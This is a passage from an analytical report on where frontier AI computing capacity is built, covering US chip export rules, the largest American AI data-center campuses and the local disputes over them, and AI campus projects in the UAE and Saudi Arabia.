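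These limits would still have left room for large clusters abroad. An American company with 5 million H100e, about what Google owned at the end of 2025, would have had to keep 2.5 million in the United States and another 1.25 million there or in allied countries. It could have put up to 350,000 in any single country outside that group, more than three times the capacity of the leading data centers of mid-2024.

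The Diffusion Rule never went into operation. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed in May 2026 guidance that companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries still needed licenses, because that requirement predated the rule.

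BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. Its replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim rule, in force while BIS collects comments until January 2027. It has no country quotas and does not limit the share of its chips that a company can place abroad. Licenses now depend on three main tests.

Whether a chip export needs a US license depends on the destination and the buyer's nationality. Licenses are again required for three groups of countries on BIS's lists, which include China and the Gulf states. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to others. In those five countries, companies with their headquarters or parent company in the United States are exempt, as long as the seller reports the shipments.

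The third test is who uses the chips. A data center anywhere in the world needs a license if it provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days to get a license. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is less than a thousandth of the computing capacity at Abilene, and far too little to train a frontier model today.

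The change affects who owns a data center more than where it is built. An American cloud company can now put most of its chips in Brazil without a license if it meets the reporting rule and rents little to Chinese customers, while a Brazilian company would need a license to build the same data center. Brazil could host the site either way, but if the American company owned it, the United States would also have jurisdiction over the owner.

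### The argument over exports

Supporters of broad exports want other countries to build on American technology before they commit to a competitor's. Leicht argues in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that the United States should make favorable deals early, before the market would produce them on its own, because early choices tend to last. The current administration shares the general aim. In its press release on the November rule, BIS (2026) commits the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

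Leicht accepts that, by volume, private companies will do most of the exporting without government help, as American hyperscalers did in Europe, and he thinks governments should generally stay out of ordinary hyperscaler projects. His argument therefore supports a small number of government deals, but it doesn't show that a country's access to American AI depends on them.

Another objection is that the United States loses control over chips once they are abroad. In *America's AI Exports Program*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends offering cloud services run by American companies to countries that are not close allies. It considers this more secure than selling them the hardware alone. An American operator can check who its customers are and cut them off, but it can't stop the host government from seizing the building or shutting off its power.

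Supporters of tight export controls are concerned first with the largest clusters. Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, defended the Diffusion Rule as a way to keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries. BIS warned that powerful models could help malicious actors develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Hosting clusters also gives a country leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real damage if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline.

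The strongest argument against keeping chips at home is that the United States may be unable to power them all. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company's biggest problem is power, not a surplus of chips, and local opposition to data centers is growing. Keeping chips at home slows American companies down if the chips then sit idle for lack of electricity. Quotas also strain relations with governments whose cooperation the United States needs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still favor giving democracies preferential access to chips, but they would rather the United States negotiate the rules with its allies than impose them.

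The two sides have partly different concerns. Countries can adopt American AI without hosting the clusters that train it, so in principle the United States could export capacity for inference and keep the largest training sites at home. But the same chips can be used for both training and inference. Limiting the size of foreign sites would separate the two uses better than limiting who owns the sites, but the November rule sets no size limit for American companies.

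### Training in one place, inference in many

During training, chips constantly exchange intermediate results and wait for each other. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that if a message and its reply can take no more than 1 millisecond, a cluster can have a radius of at most about 50 km. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km in that time, just enough for a round trip between machines on opposite edges, 100 km apart.

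Companies can train frontier models across distant sites, although the same paper concludes that they can't, however much bandwidth they have. Chips that share a single calculation have to be close together, but a company can give each site its own part of the training data and combine the sites' results once per step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the 25 milliseconds that a signal needs to travel from Texas to New York and back hardly matter. The sites would still need a great deal of bandwidth and reliable links, and these requirements are good reasons to prefer a single site.

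A developer that wants a single site needs all its power in one place, which most of the world's grids cannot supply. GZERO Media (2026) reports that for training, access to electricity and land often matters more than geography, which helps explain the appeal of places such as Trinidad and Tobago. Copyright rules may also make frontier training difficult in some countries.

Inference is much easier to divide than training. Each request is a separate job for a small group of chips, so a company can serve its users from one huge campus or from many smaller sites. It can use 50 MW grid connections in two different countries, though neither would be much use for frontier training.

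Inference sites for chatbots hardly need to be near users, because a model takes so long to write an answer that small delays make little difference. GZERO Media reports that inference sites have to be much closer to users because even small delays matter, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that delay is not a significant factor in most AI use today. They expect it to matter more as uses such as live translation and industrial robots spread, because some of these systems will depend on a data center for calculations too large for the device.

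Law is now a stronger reason to spread inference across countries. Many countries have privacy or data sovereignty laws that require companies to process some data within their borders. A hospital or ministry may therefore need a model that runs in its own country, even if one hosted abroad would respond just as fast. Similar pressures led cloud companies to build data centers around the world over the past two decades.

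Developers can use the same data center for training and inference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that developers train models in a data center while its chips are new, then use it for inference as the chips age. If so, many of today's training sites will be used to answer users' requests within a few years, and the countries that had power available for training will also host much of the world's inference.

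## United States: the largest operating campuses

The five largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's database are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia, and none had AI chips running before June 2025. By the end of November 2026, they had a combined 4.4 GW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 4.85 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly a seventh of the world's AI compute, if the total is still near the 32 million H100 equivalents that Epoch's September figures imply.

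### Five campuses in five states

The power and computing figures below are Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026.

| Campus | Chip owner | User | First AI chips running | IT power (MW) | H100e | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | October 2025 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | Gas turbines in Mississippi |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | June 2025 | 1,037 | 818,000 | Probably the grid |
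| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | September 2025 | 824 | 1,019,000 | On-site gas and the grid |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | October 2025 | 676 | 770,000 | On-site gas, probably also the grid |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | October 2025 | 636 | 769,000 | The grid |

SpaceXAI trains its chatbot, Grok, at Colossus 2, and Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor also use the campus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first cluster to October 2025, eight months after builders began clearing land next to an existing building. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors that this cluster had about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch takes that figure to cover only the servers, and other IT equipment brings the total to 239 MW. Capacity doubled by April 2026 and nearly doubled again by June, to 946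 MW.

On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and ranked New Carlisle first. The newer estimate is 300 MW higher and corresponds to about 580,000 Blackwell chips in all. In August, Epoch had expected no further increase until a third building opened in early 2027, so either SpaceXAI has built faster than expected or the earlier figure was too low. The company's older site in Memphis has 340 MW of IT power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site.

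Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic and uses its own Trainium2 chips there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that seven buildings were running by June 2025, with 398 MW of IT power, making the campus the largest in the world by computing capacity at the time. That October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were running. The campus now has 18 buildings, and Epoch expects another 14 by March 2028. The buildings use outside air for cooling, so Epoch dates them by their roofs and generators instead of cooling units. Epoch records backup generators but no power plant, which suggests the campus runs on grid power.

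At Abilene, builders began clearing land in May 2024, and the first building was in full operation 16 months later. Epoch AI reports that the campus uses on-site gas and grid power, including local wind. An existing 200 MW substation could supply the first two buildings. The other six needed much more power, and Epoch AI judged from satellite images that a new 1 GW substation was close to completion in January 2026.

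Meta's Prometheus consists of weatherproof tents, conventional buildings and space in other companies' data centers, spread along a business park. Meta put up some of the tents faster than it could power them. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* cites infrared drone video from August 31, 2026, showing heat from the roof vents of four tents in a group of six. At the gas plant next to them, about 69 percent of the turbine capacity was running. Another 12 tents farther north looked finished but had no power.

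Epoch reached its figure of 676 MW by assuming that the gas plants for the first group and for six of the northern tents were fully operating by November 30, as planning documents indicated. The last six tents may have to wait for a third gas plant, due in 2028, in which case no chips will run in them for nearly two years after they are finished.

QTS built Fairwater Atlanta, and Microsoft rents it and owns the chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a likely user and thinks the site provides it with training compute (*Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*). Two buildings opened in October 2025 and two more in June 2026. The campus draws power from a 230-kilovolt line that connects most closely to coal and gas plants, according to Lockwood. Microsoft has a second Fairwater site in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, and said it had spread the program over several regions to get enough power (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

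The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table because the totals for New Carlisle, Abilene and Prometheus include buildings that Epoch only estimates have opened since mid-October. Without those buildings, New Carlisle would have 910 MW, Abilene 618 MW and Prometheus 471 MW, and Atlanta would move from fifth to third.

Construction has also been slower than Epoch AI expected. In November 2025, Epoch forecast that all five campuses would probably pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026, though it called Atlanta borderline. With Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other overhead, New Carlisle passed 1 GW around March 2026 instead of January, and Colossus 2 around June instead of February. Abilene did so around November 2026. Prometheus and Atlanta are still below 1 GW.

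### Power and computing capacity

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Campus | Chips | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia B200 | 1,209 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,184 |
| Prometheus | Nvidia B300 | 1,139 |
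| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 789 |

In October 2025, Amazon's New Carlisle campus had about 500,000 chips, 398 MW and 300,000 H100e, or 0.8 kW of IT power and 0.6 H100e per chip. A Blackwell chip at Abilene takes about 2.1 kW and provides 2.5 H100e, which is 2.6 times the power for about four times the computing. Amazon will probably narrow the gap with its next expansion. Epoch assumes the 14 new buildings will hold the newer Trainium3, and its projection works out to about 1,045 H100e per added megawatt.

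The other four campuses use the same generation of Nvidia chips and differ by less than 10 percent. Prometheus has 6 percent more power than Atlanta but the same computing capacity, probably because the B300 draws more power than the B200 for the same 8-bit performance.

Better chips also explain why the largest site has grown faster in computing capacity than in power. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months in H100e but only every ten months in megawatts. If both trends are right, computing per watt at the largest sites has doubled about every 23 months. A regulator that capped data centers' power would therefore have to keep lowering the cap to hold their computing capacity constant.

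### How sites are spread among the states

The number of sites in a state is a poor guide to its computing capacity. Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa have 37 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, but only two of the five largest campuses. Three of Nebraska's four sites are Google campuses in Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln, which together had about 350,000 H100e in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's site data. Colossus 2 now has more than four times that capacity.

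Texas has by far the most sites, but Memphis alone comes close to it in capacity. The same data cover ten Texas sites, including Abilene, that were running or due to start by this autumn. If they all opened on time, they have about 2.2 million H100e in total, compared with 1.75 million at the two Colossus sites in Memphis.

Computing capacity is also concentrated in central Ohio. Google had about 520,000 H100e at three sites there by May 2026, close to Meta's Prometheus, which has 770,000. This gives the area nearly 1.3 million H100e, more than Abilene. The two competing developers therefore depend on the same state government and, at least in part, on the same regional grid.

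Epoch notes that many new sites in the Midwest and South are near major power infrastructure and fiber networks. Google has spread its chips over campuses in at least nine states, and none of those campuses is among the five largest. A developer with many medium-sized sites can lose one to a local dispute without losing much of its capacity, whereas SpaceXAI has nearly all of its known capacity in one city.

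### What state and local governments control

Local governments decide whether a company may build on a given site. The planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, postponed a decision on an Amazon data center because of "unanswered questions", according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

States have more influence over electricity. State regulators oversee utilities' rates and their terms for serving large customers. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes a rule at AEP Ohio, the utility in the New Albany area, under which data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they have reserved, even if they use less. A company that reserves 1,000 MW and uses 300 would pay for 850. The rule discourages speculative requests and makes households less likely to pay for unneeded power lines. But Ohio is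 part of PJM, a grid that covers all or part of 13 states, so it can't settle every supply question on its own.

Air quality rules matter most where a company generates its own power. A gas plant that powers a campus around the clock pollutes far more than backup generators, which seldom run, and gives opponents much more to challenge. State or county agencies issue the air permits, mostly under the federal Clean Air Act.

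Many states also offer tax breaks. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost of almost $3.3 billion, according to research by the advocacy group Good Jobs First (cited in Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In the Carnegie model, state tax incentives are worth only about 3 percent of a data center's value. That could move a project from one state to another, but is unlikely on its own to decide whether a company builds in the United States.

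### The gas turbines at Southaven

The dispute over Colossus 2 involves a county, two states and the federal government. xAI brought in gas turbines because the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity in time. It had already used more than 30 temporary turbines at Colossus 1, where the Shelby County Health Department permitted 15 permanent ones in July 2025. The civil rights organization NAACP and the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green appealed that permit. After a seven-hour hearing in December, the county's air pollution board voted six to one to uphold it, according to the Tri-State Defender.

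Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2, about 6 miles away. The purchase came as local and state leaders increasingly opposed more gas generation around Memphis. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines needed no air permits because they counted as mobile and temporary, since each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year.

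The plant started with 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by the following June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). State regulators counted 69 in July 2026, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Those 69 turbines had a combined capacity of about 1,775 MW. Assuming Epoch's default overhead, Colossus 2 now needs about 1,740 MW of facility power at its peak, so the turbines could just supply the whole campus if all of them ran.

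People in Southaven live with the noise and exhaust of a power plant that serves a data center in another state. One family told Gaffney that the noise keeps their children awake at night, and a $7 million sound wall has done little to help. Some residents have filed a class action over lost sleep and falling property values.

In April 2026, the NAACP and two other groups appealed against a state permit that allows an xAI affiliate to run 41 turbines at Southaven, according to the NAACP (2026). That month the NAACP also sued xAI in federal court under the Clean Air Act. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint, which alleges that the company installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025. According to the complaint, there are at least 27 turbines, which could emit an estimated 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen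 oxides, a main cause of smog. The NAACP is seeking court-ordered pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

Penalties alone might not change much. One violation could cost up to $45 million a year, and if the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total could reach about $1.2 billion a year. Cleanview, an energy data firm, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month for computing, so one month of payments would cover a year's maximum penalty. An order to stop the turbines until they had pollution controls would threaten the campus much more.

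The federal government sided with xAI in June. The Justice Department argued that the NAACP's suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" because the turbines power AI that the military uses, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*. Mississippi's governor also supported dismissing the suit. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could support national security work.

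On October 19, the court refused the Justice Department's request to end the case, and on October 30 Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She found that the state regulator had notified xAI that it considered the turbines exempt, but that this view did not bind the court. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted. SpaceX had not commented publicly by November 1.

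The ruling lets the suit proceed but does not decide it or shut down any turbines. It reduces the advantage of moving to a state with a lenient regulator, because residents can still enforce federal air law in court. So far the dispute has not stopped the campus from growing, and Colossus 2 now has about five times the IT power it had in October 2025.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

Opposition has spread well beyond Memphis. On the day of the midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents won 40 of them, according to Williams's *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (2026). Some measures were outright bans, and others were moratoriums, which stop new projects for a limited time. Mahoney's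 *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Anger over utility bills and pollution drove many of the ballot results. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also mentions land use and local control. Few of these concerns are specific to AI. A campus that trained models for a foreign company, or stored ordinary business data, would put the same strain on the local grid.

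The results probably overstate national opposition, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already fighting a project. They are still a serious problem for developers, because the places with the spare land and power they want are often small communities where a few hundred votes can decide the outcome.

A policy change in Texas could matter more than all 41 measures. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during the campaign for a statewide moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. The legislature's next regular session starts in January 2027, so the restrictions now matter more than the moratorium. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, but he will have no vote on it as a US senator. Ruddock also reports that the incoming agriculture commissioner wants to support communities fighting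 data centers.

Most limits on construction don't apply to existing buildings, but campuses that open one building at a time, such as New Carlisle, may need further permits before they reach their planned size. If a state ends its sales tax exemption, owners can keep using the chips they have already installed. But they replace chips every few years, and sales tax on each new generation would be expensive.

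### Whether capacity has moved abroad

There is no good evidence that local opposition has yet moved frontier capacity out of the United States. In the clearest case of a company avoiding local resistance, xAI moved its turbines only a few miles, to Southaven, and kept its chips in Memphis. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene, Microsoft took over the neighboring site. Microsoft also went to several American regions in search of power.

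Every data center that has held the record for computing capacity in Epoch AI's data since August 2024 is in the United States. The five with the largest planned capacity in Epoch's November 6 list are also in the United States, in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. Epoch expects them to reach a combined 9.1 GW of IT power by the end of 2028, about twice what the five largest have today.

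These plans are weak evidence about the effect of the November votes, however, because companies chose all the sites before the elections. They had also already chosen the large foreign campuses now under construction. Stargate UAE, for example, was in Epoch's data by mid-2025. If the votes push companies abroad, the change will appear first in the sites they choose in 2027, and in running chips a year or two later.

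A company that loses a vote in one town can usually try another town or state, which will likely remain easier than moving abroad. A foreign site may need an export license, and few countries can supply a gigawatt to a single campus. Moving abroad would become more attractive if opposition slowed projects nationwide by about a year, enough to drop the United States to fifth place in the Carnegie model. Restrictions in Texas and several other large states could cause a delay that long, though forty local defeats probably would not.

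## United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The largest AI campus planned outside the United States is in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). By early December 2026, two of its buildings were finished, but there were no reports of chips running in them. Saudi Arabia has announced more capacity but appears to have built less of it. Both countries have plenty of energy and state money, but they depend on American chips and want American tenants. Since March 2026, Iran has repeatedly struck data centers in the region.

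### The UAE–US campus and Stargate UAE

President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the campus on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes 5 GW of capacity on 10 square miles, with nuclear, solar and gas power. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. The department expected American hyperscalers to serve those people from Abu Dhabi, which would make the campus mainly a place for inference.

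Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, the AI company that leads the Emirati side of the project. Khazna Data Centers, a developer that G42 backs, constructs the buildings. American companies are to help operate the campus, and only US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers are supposed to get its computing power.

The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster and the first foreign site OpenAI announced for its Stargate program. It will cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the cluster will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

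With chips like those at Abilene, 1 GW of IT power provides about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, or 70 percent of what OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025. The UAE's roughly 11 million people could probably use only a small part of that, so most of the cluster would have to serve other countries or train models.

It is unclear how much of the Abu Dhabi project's computing capacity OpenAI will use. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues) reports that OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites and that the project has apparently stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. OpenAI told Reuters in September 2026 that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE but gave no figures.

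The full 5 GW campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. At full load, the campus would use 44 terawatt-hours a year, which implies national demand of about 175 terawatt-hours. The first 200 MW would need about 1 percent of national demand, so a power shortage is unlikely to delay it.

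### Two finished buildings

Khazna has finished the two buildings that will provide the first 200 MW, and the site is entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Engineers test the power, cooling and network equipment at this stage, before the operator starts using the computers. Nagraj (2026) reported the same milestone on December 8 in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, a smaller emirate to the north-east.

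The campus therefore probably had no capacity in regular use in early December. If the 200 MW is IT power and the chips are like those at Abilene, the two buildings will hold about 95,000 chips, or 240,000 H100e. That is a quarter of Abilene's capacity and slightly more than Epoch AI's combined estimate for the four Chinese sites owned by Alibaba, Huawei and Envision Galaxy.

Announcements about the "first phase" can make the project look further along than it is. Reuters uses the term for the whole 1 GW cluster, but a photo caption in Nagraj's article describes the first phase as complete when only a fifth of that capacity has finished buildings. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would be operational before the end of the year. In September, Khazna promised to "deliver" 200 MW in the fourth quarter. A developer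 can deliver a building before any chips run in it, so Khazna could keep its promise even if computing starts in 2027.

Any delay so far is small. The buildings were finished about 19 months after the unveiling, and the Carnegie model's 22-month timeline for the UAE would end in March 2027.

### Chip licenses for the UAE

The UAE and the United States signed an AI cooperation framework in May 2025. Under a preliminary agreement that year, the UAE could import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers. The first condition may have required little change, since a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, cited by DW, dates the break with China to 2023.

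In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. That many GB300s are equivalent to about 88,000 H100s and need roughly 75 MW of IT power, so G42's allowance would have filled little more than a third of the first two buildings.

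The United States went much further in July 2026. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced that the UAE government and certain companies could receive AI chips in the country without a license. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains how this works. Chips for the UAE still need a license by default, but the requirement falls away if every recipient and end user in the country is on an approved list. The list includes:

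- the UAE government;
- two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42;
- eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Anthropic is not among them. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Department is supposed to decide within 30 days. BIS will also look favorably on license applications from MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor.

G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on April 6, 2027, and need licenses again, unless they have become US companies by then. If they lose it, OpenAI and Oracle could still bring in chips without licenses, provided that G42 was neither the recipient nor an end user. If G42 and Core42 become US companies, the United States could claim jurisdiction over the company that leads the campus as well as over its American tenants.

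Sending chips to the UAE for Chinese companies still requires a license. The UAE's exemptions appear to remain in effect after the BIS rule of November 2026, since Morrison Foerster doesn't list their removal among the main changes.

BIS justifies the UAE's new status by citing the country's military partnership with the United States, including its support during the war with Iran, and its commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed that it would match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure.

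Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the decision, saying that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump cryptocurrency company. She also cited reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that doesn't belong to the multilateral export control regimes.

A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the new rule ends the debate within the administration over companies such as G42. The rule gives officials less control over chip exports. When each large order needed a license, they could refuse the next order if chips from the last one had gone missing. Now they would have to remove the company from the list, which is a bigger step to take against a military partner.

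### Microsoft's chips in the UAE

Microsoft had AI chips in the UAE before the campus existed. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) puts Microsoft's spending there at $15 billion. In November 2025, Microsoft gave a figure of $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. The company said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there under the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more in September 2025.

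The A100 preceded the H100 and has less than a third of its peak 8-bit performance. All 81,900 come to about 26,000 H100e, or 2.5 percent of the capacity at Abilene. This is very little capacity for $15.2 billion, but the sum also covers a stake in G42, ordinary cloud services and several years of future spending.

Microsoft said it used its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so the country was already hosting some frontier inference on a small scale in 2025. Microsoft has not needed licenses for its chips there since July 2026, so the old licensed totals no longer limit how much it can install.

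### Humain's plans and building sites

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, and the oil company Aramco has a 49 percent stake, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Fattah and colleagues report that Humain plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) gives a target of 1.9 GW by 2030, with further expansion later. The two figures are compatible if most of the 6 GW comes after 2030.

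The sites under construction are much smaller. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported on September 1 that Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, the industrial part of the Neom development on the Red Sea. In *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, Martin (2026) reports that DataVolt wants to build its $1 billion data center there faster than usual and sell computing power abroad.

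In October, Humain was still looking for a builder for Al-Saad, a 100 MW site in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion, with an option to expand to 200 MW.

| Project | Announced size | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | Two buildings for 200 MW finished and entering commissioning |
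| Khazna data center, Ajman | 100 MW | Close to delivery |
| Oxagon campus, Neom | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender in October |
| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | 500 MW | Announced |

The projects in the table add up to 7.2 GW. About 4 percent of that has a building that is finished or nearly so.

Humain's funding is less certain than G42's. At Stargate UAE's cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, 6 GW would cost $180 billion. Fattah and colleagues report that Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, which would pay for about 80 MW at that price.

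Humain has also started to borrow. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported two loans in November from the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender. According to Nexithon Technologies, up to $293 million is for chips with about 25 MW of IT power, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could support 1 GW.

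The second loan, for grid connections, works out to $0.37 million per megawatt, about 30 times less than the chip loan's $11.7 million. At that price, Humain can afford to build grid connections years before it needs them, so the loan is weak evidence that it will fill 1 GW with chips. Nexithon Technologies interprets the loan as a bet that grid connections, rather than chips, will become the bottleneck, but their low cost may be a simpler explanation.

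### American tenants in Saudi Arabia

The largest project with a named American developer is the 500 MW site that Humain and xAI, now SpaceXAI, announced in November 2025. It would be about 50% larger than xAI's first data center in Memphis. Public reports of Humain's construction do not name xAI as a tenant, so the site still counts as only announced.

The 2026 deals are smaller. In October, Humain agreed with Nvidia on up to 84 MW of new capacity, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that this means about 27,000 chips. The first chips were due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the rest, from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation, in 2027.

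Even if they were all Blackwell chips, they would provide about 68,000 H100e. That is more than twice Microsoft's licensed total in the UAE, but only 7 percent of Abilene's capacity.

Amazon plans to make up to 50 MW available by 2028 in what Fattah and colleagues call Saudi Arabia's first "AI Zone". Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, is the first customer at Humain's Neom campus, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

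Microsoft and Amazon are also opening general cloud regions, groups of data centers that serve one area. Microsoft planned to open its region to customers in November 2026. Amazon's $5.3 billion region was due in December, according to *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews. These regions will run all kinds of software, and the amount of AI hardware in them is not public.

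Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's privileges in July, so companies there, including American ones, still need a license for advanced chips. Humain's allowance of 35,000 GB300 chips could cover the October deal if earlier orders hadn't used it up, but a Vera Rubin chip would probably count as more than one GB300. The 500 MW xAI site would need far more than 35,000 chips. At 2.1 kW of IT power per Blackwell chip, as at Abilene, 500 MW could power nearly 240,000.

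### The attacks on data centers

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf neighbors that host American forces. On March 1, "objects" struck an Amazon data center in the UAE and started a fire, according to Semafor. In all, the March attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Soliman writes that this was the first time military action had disrupted the services of a major American technology company.

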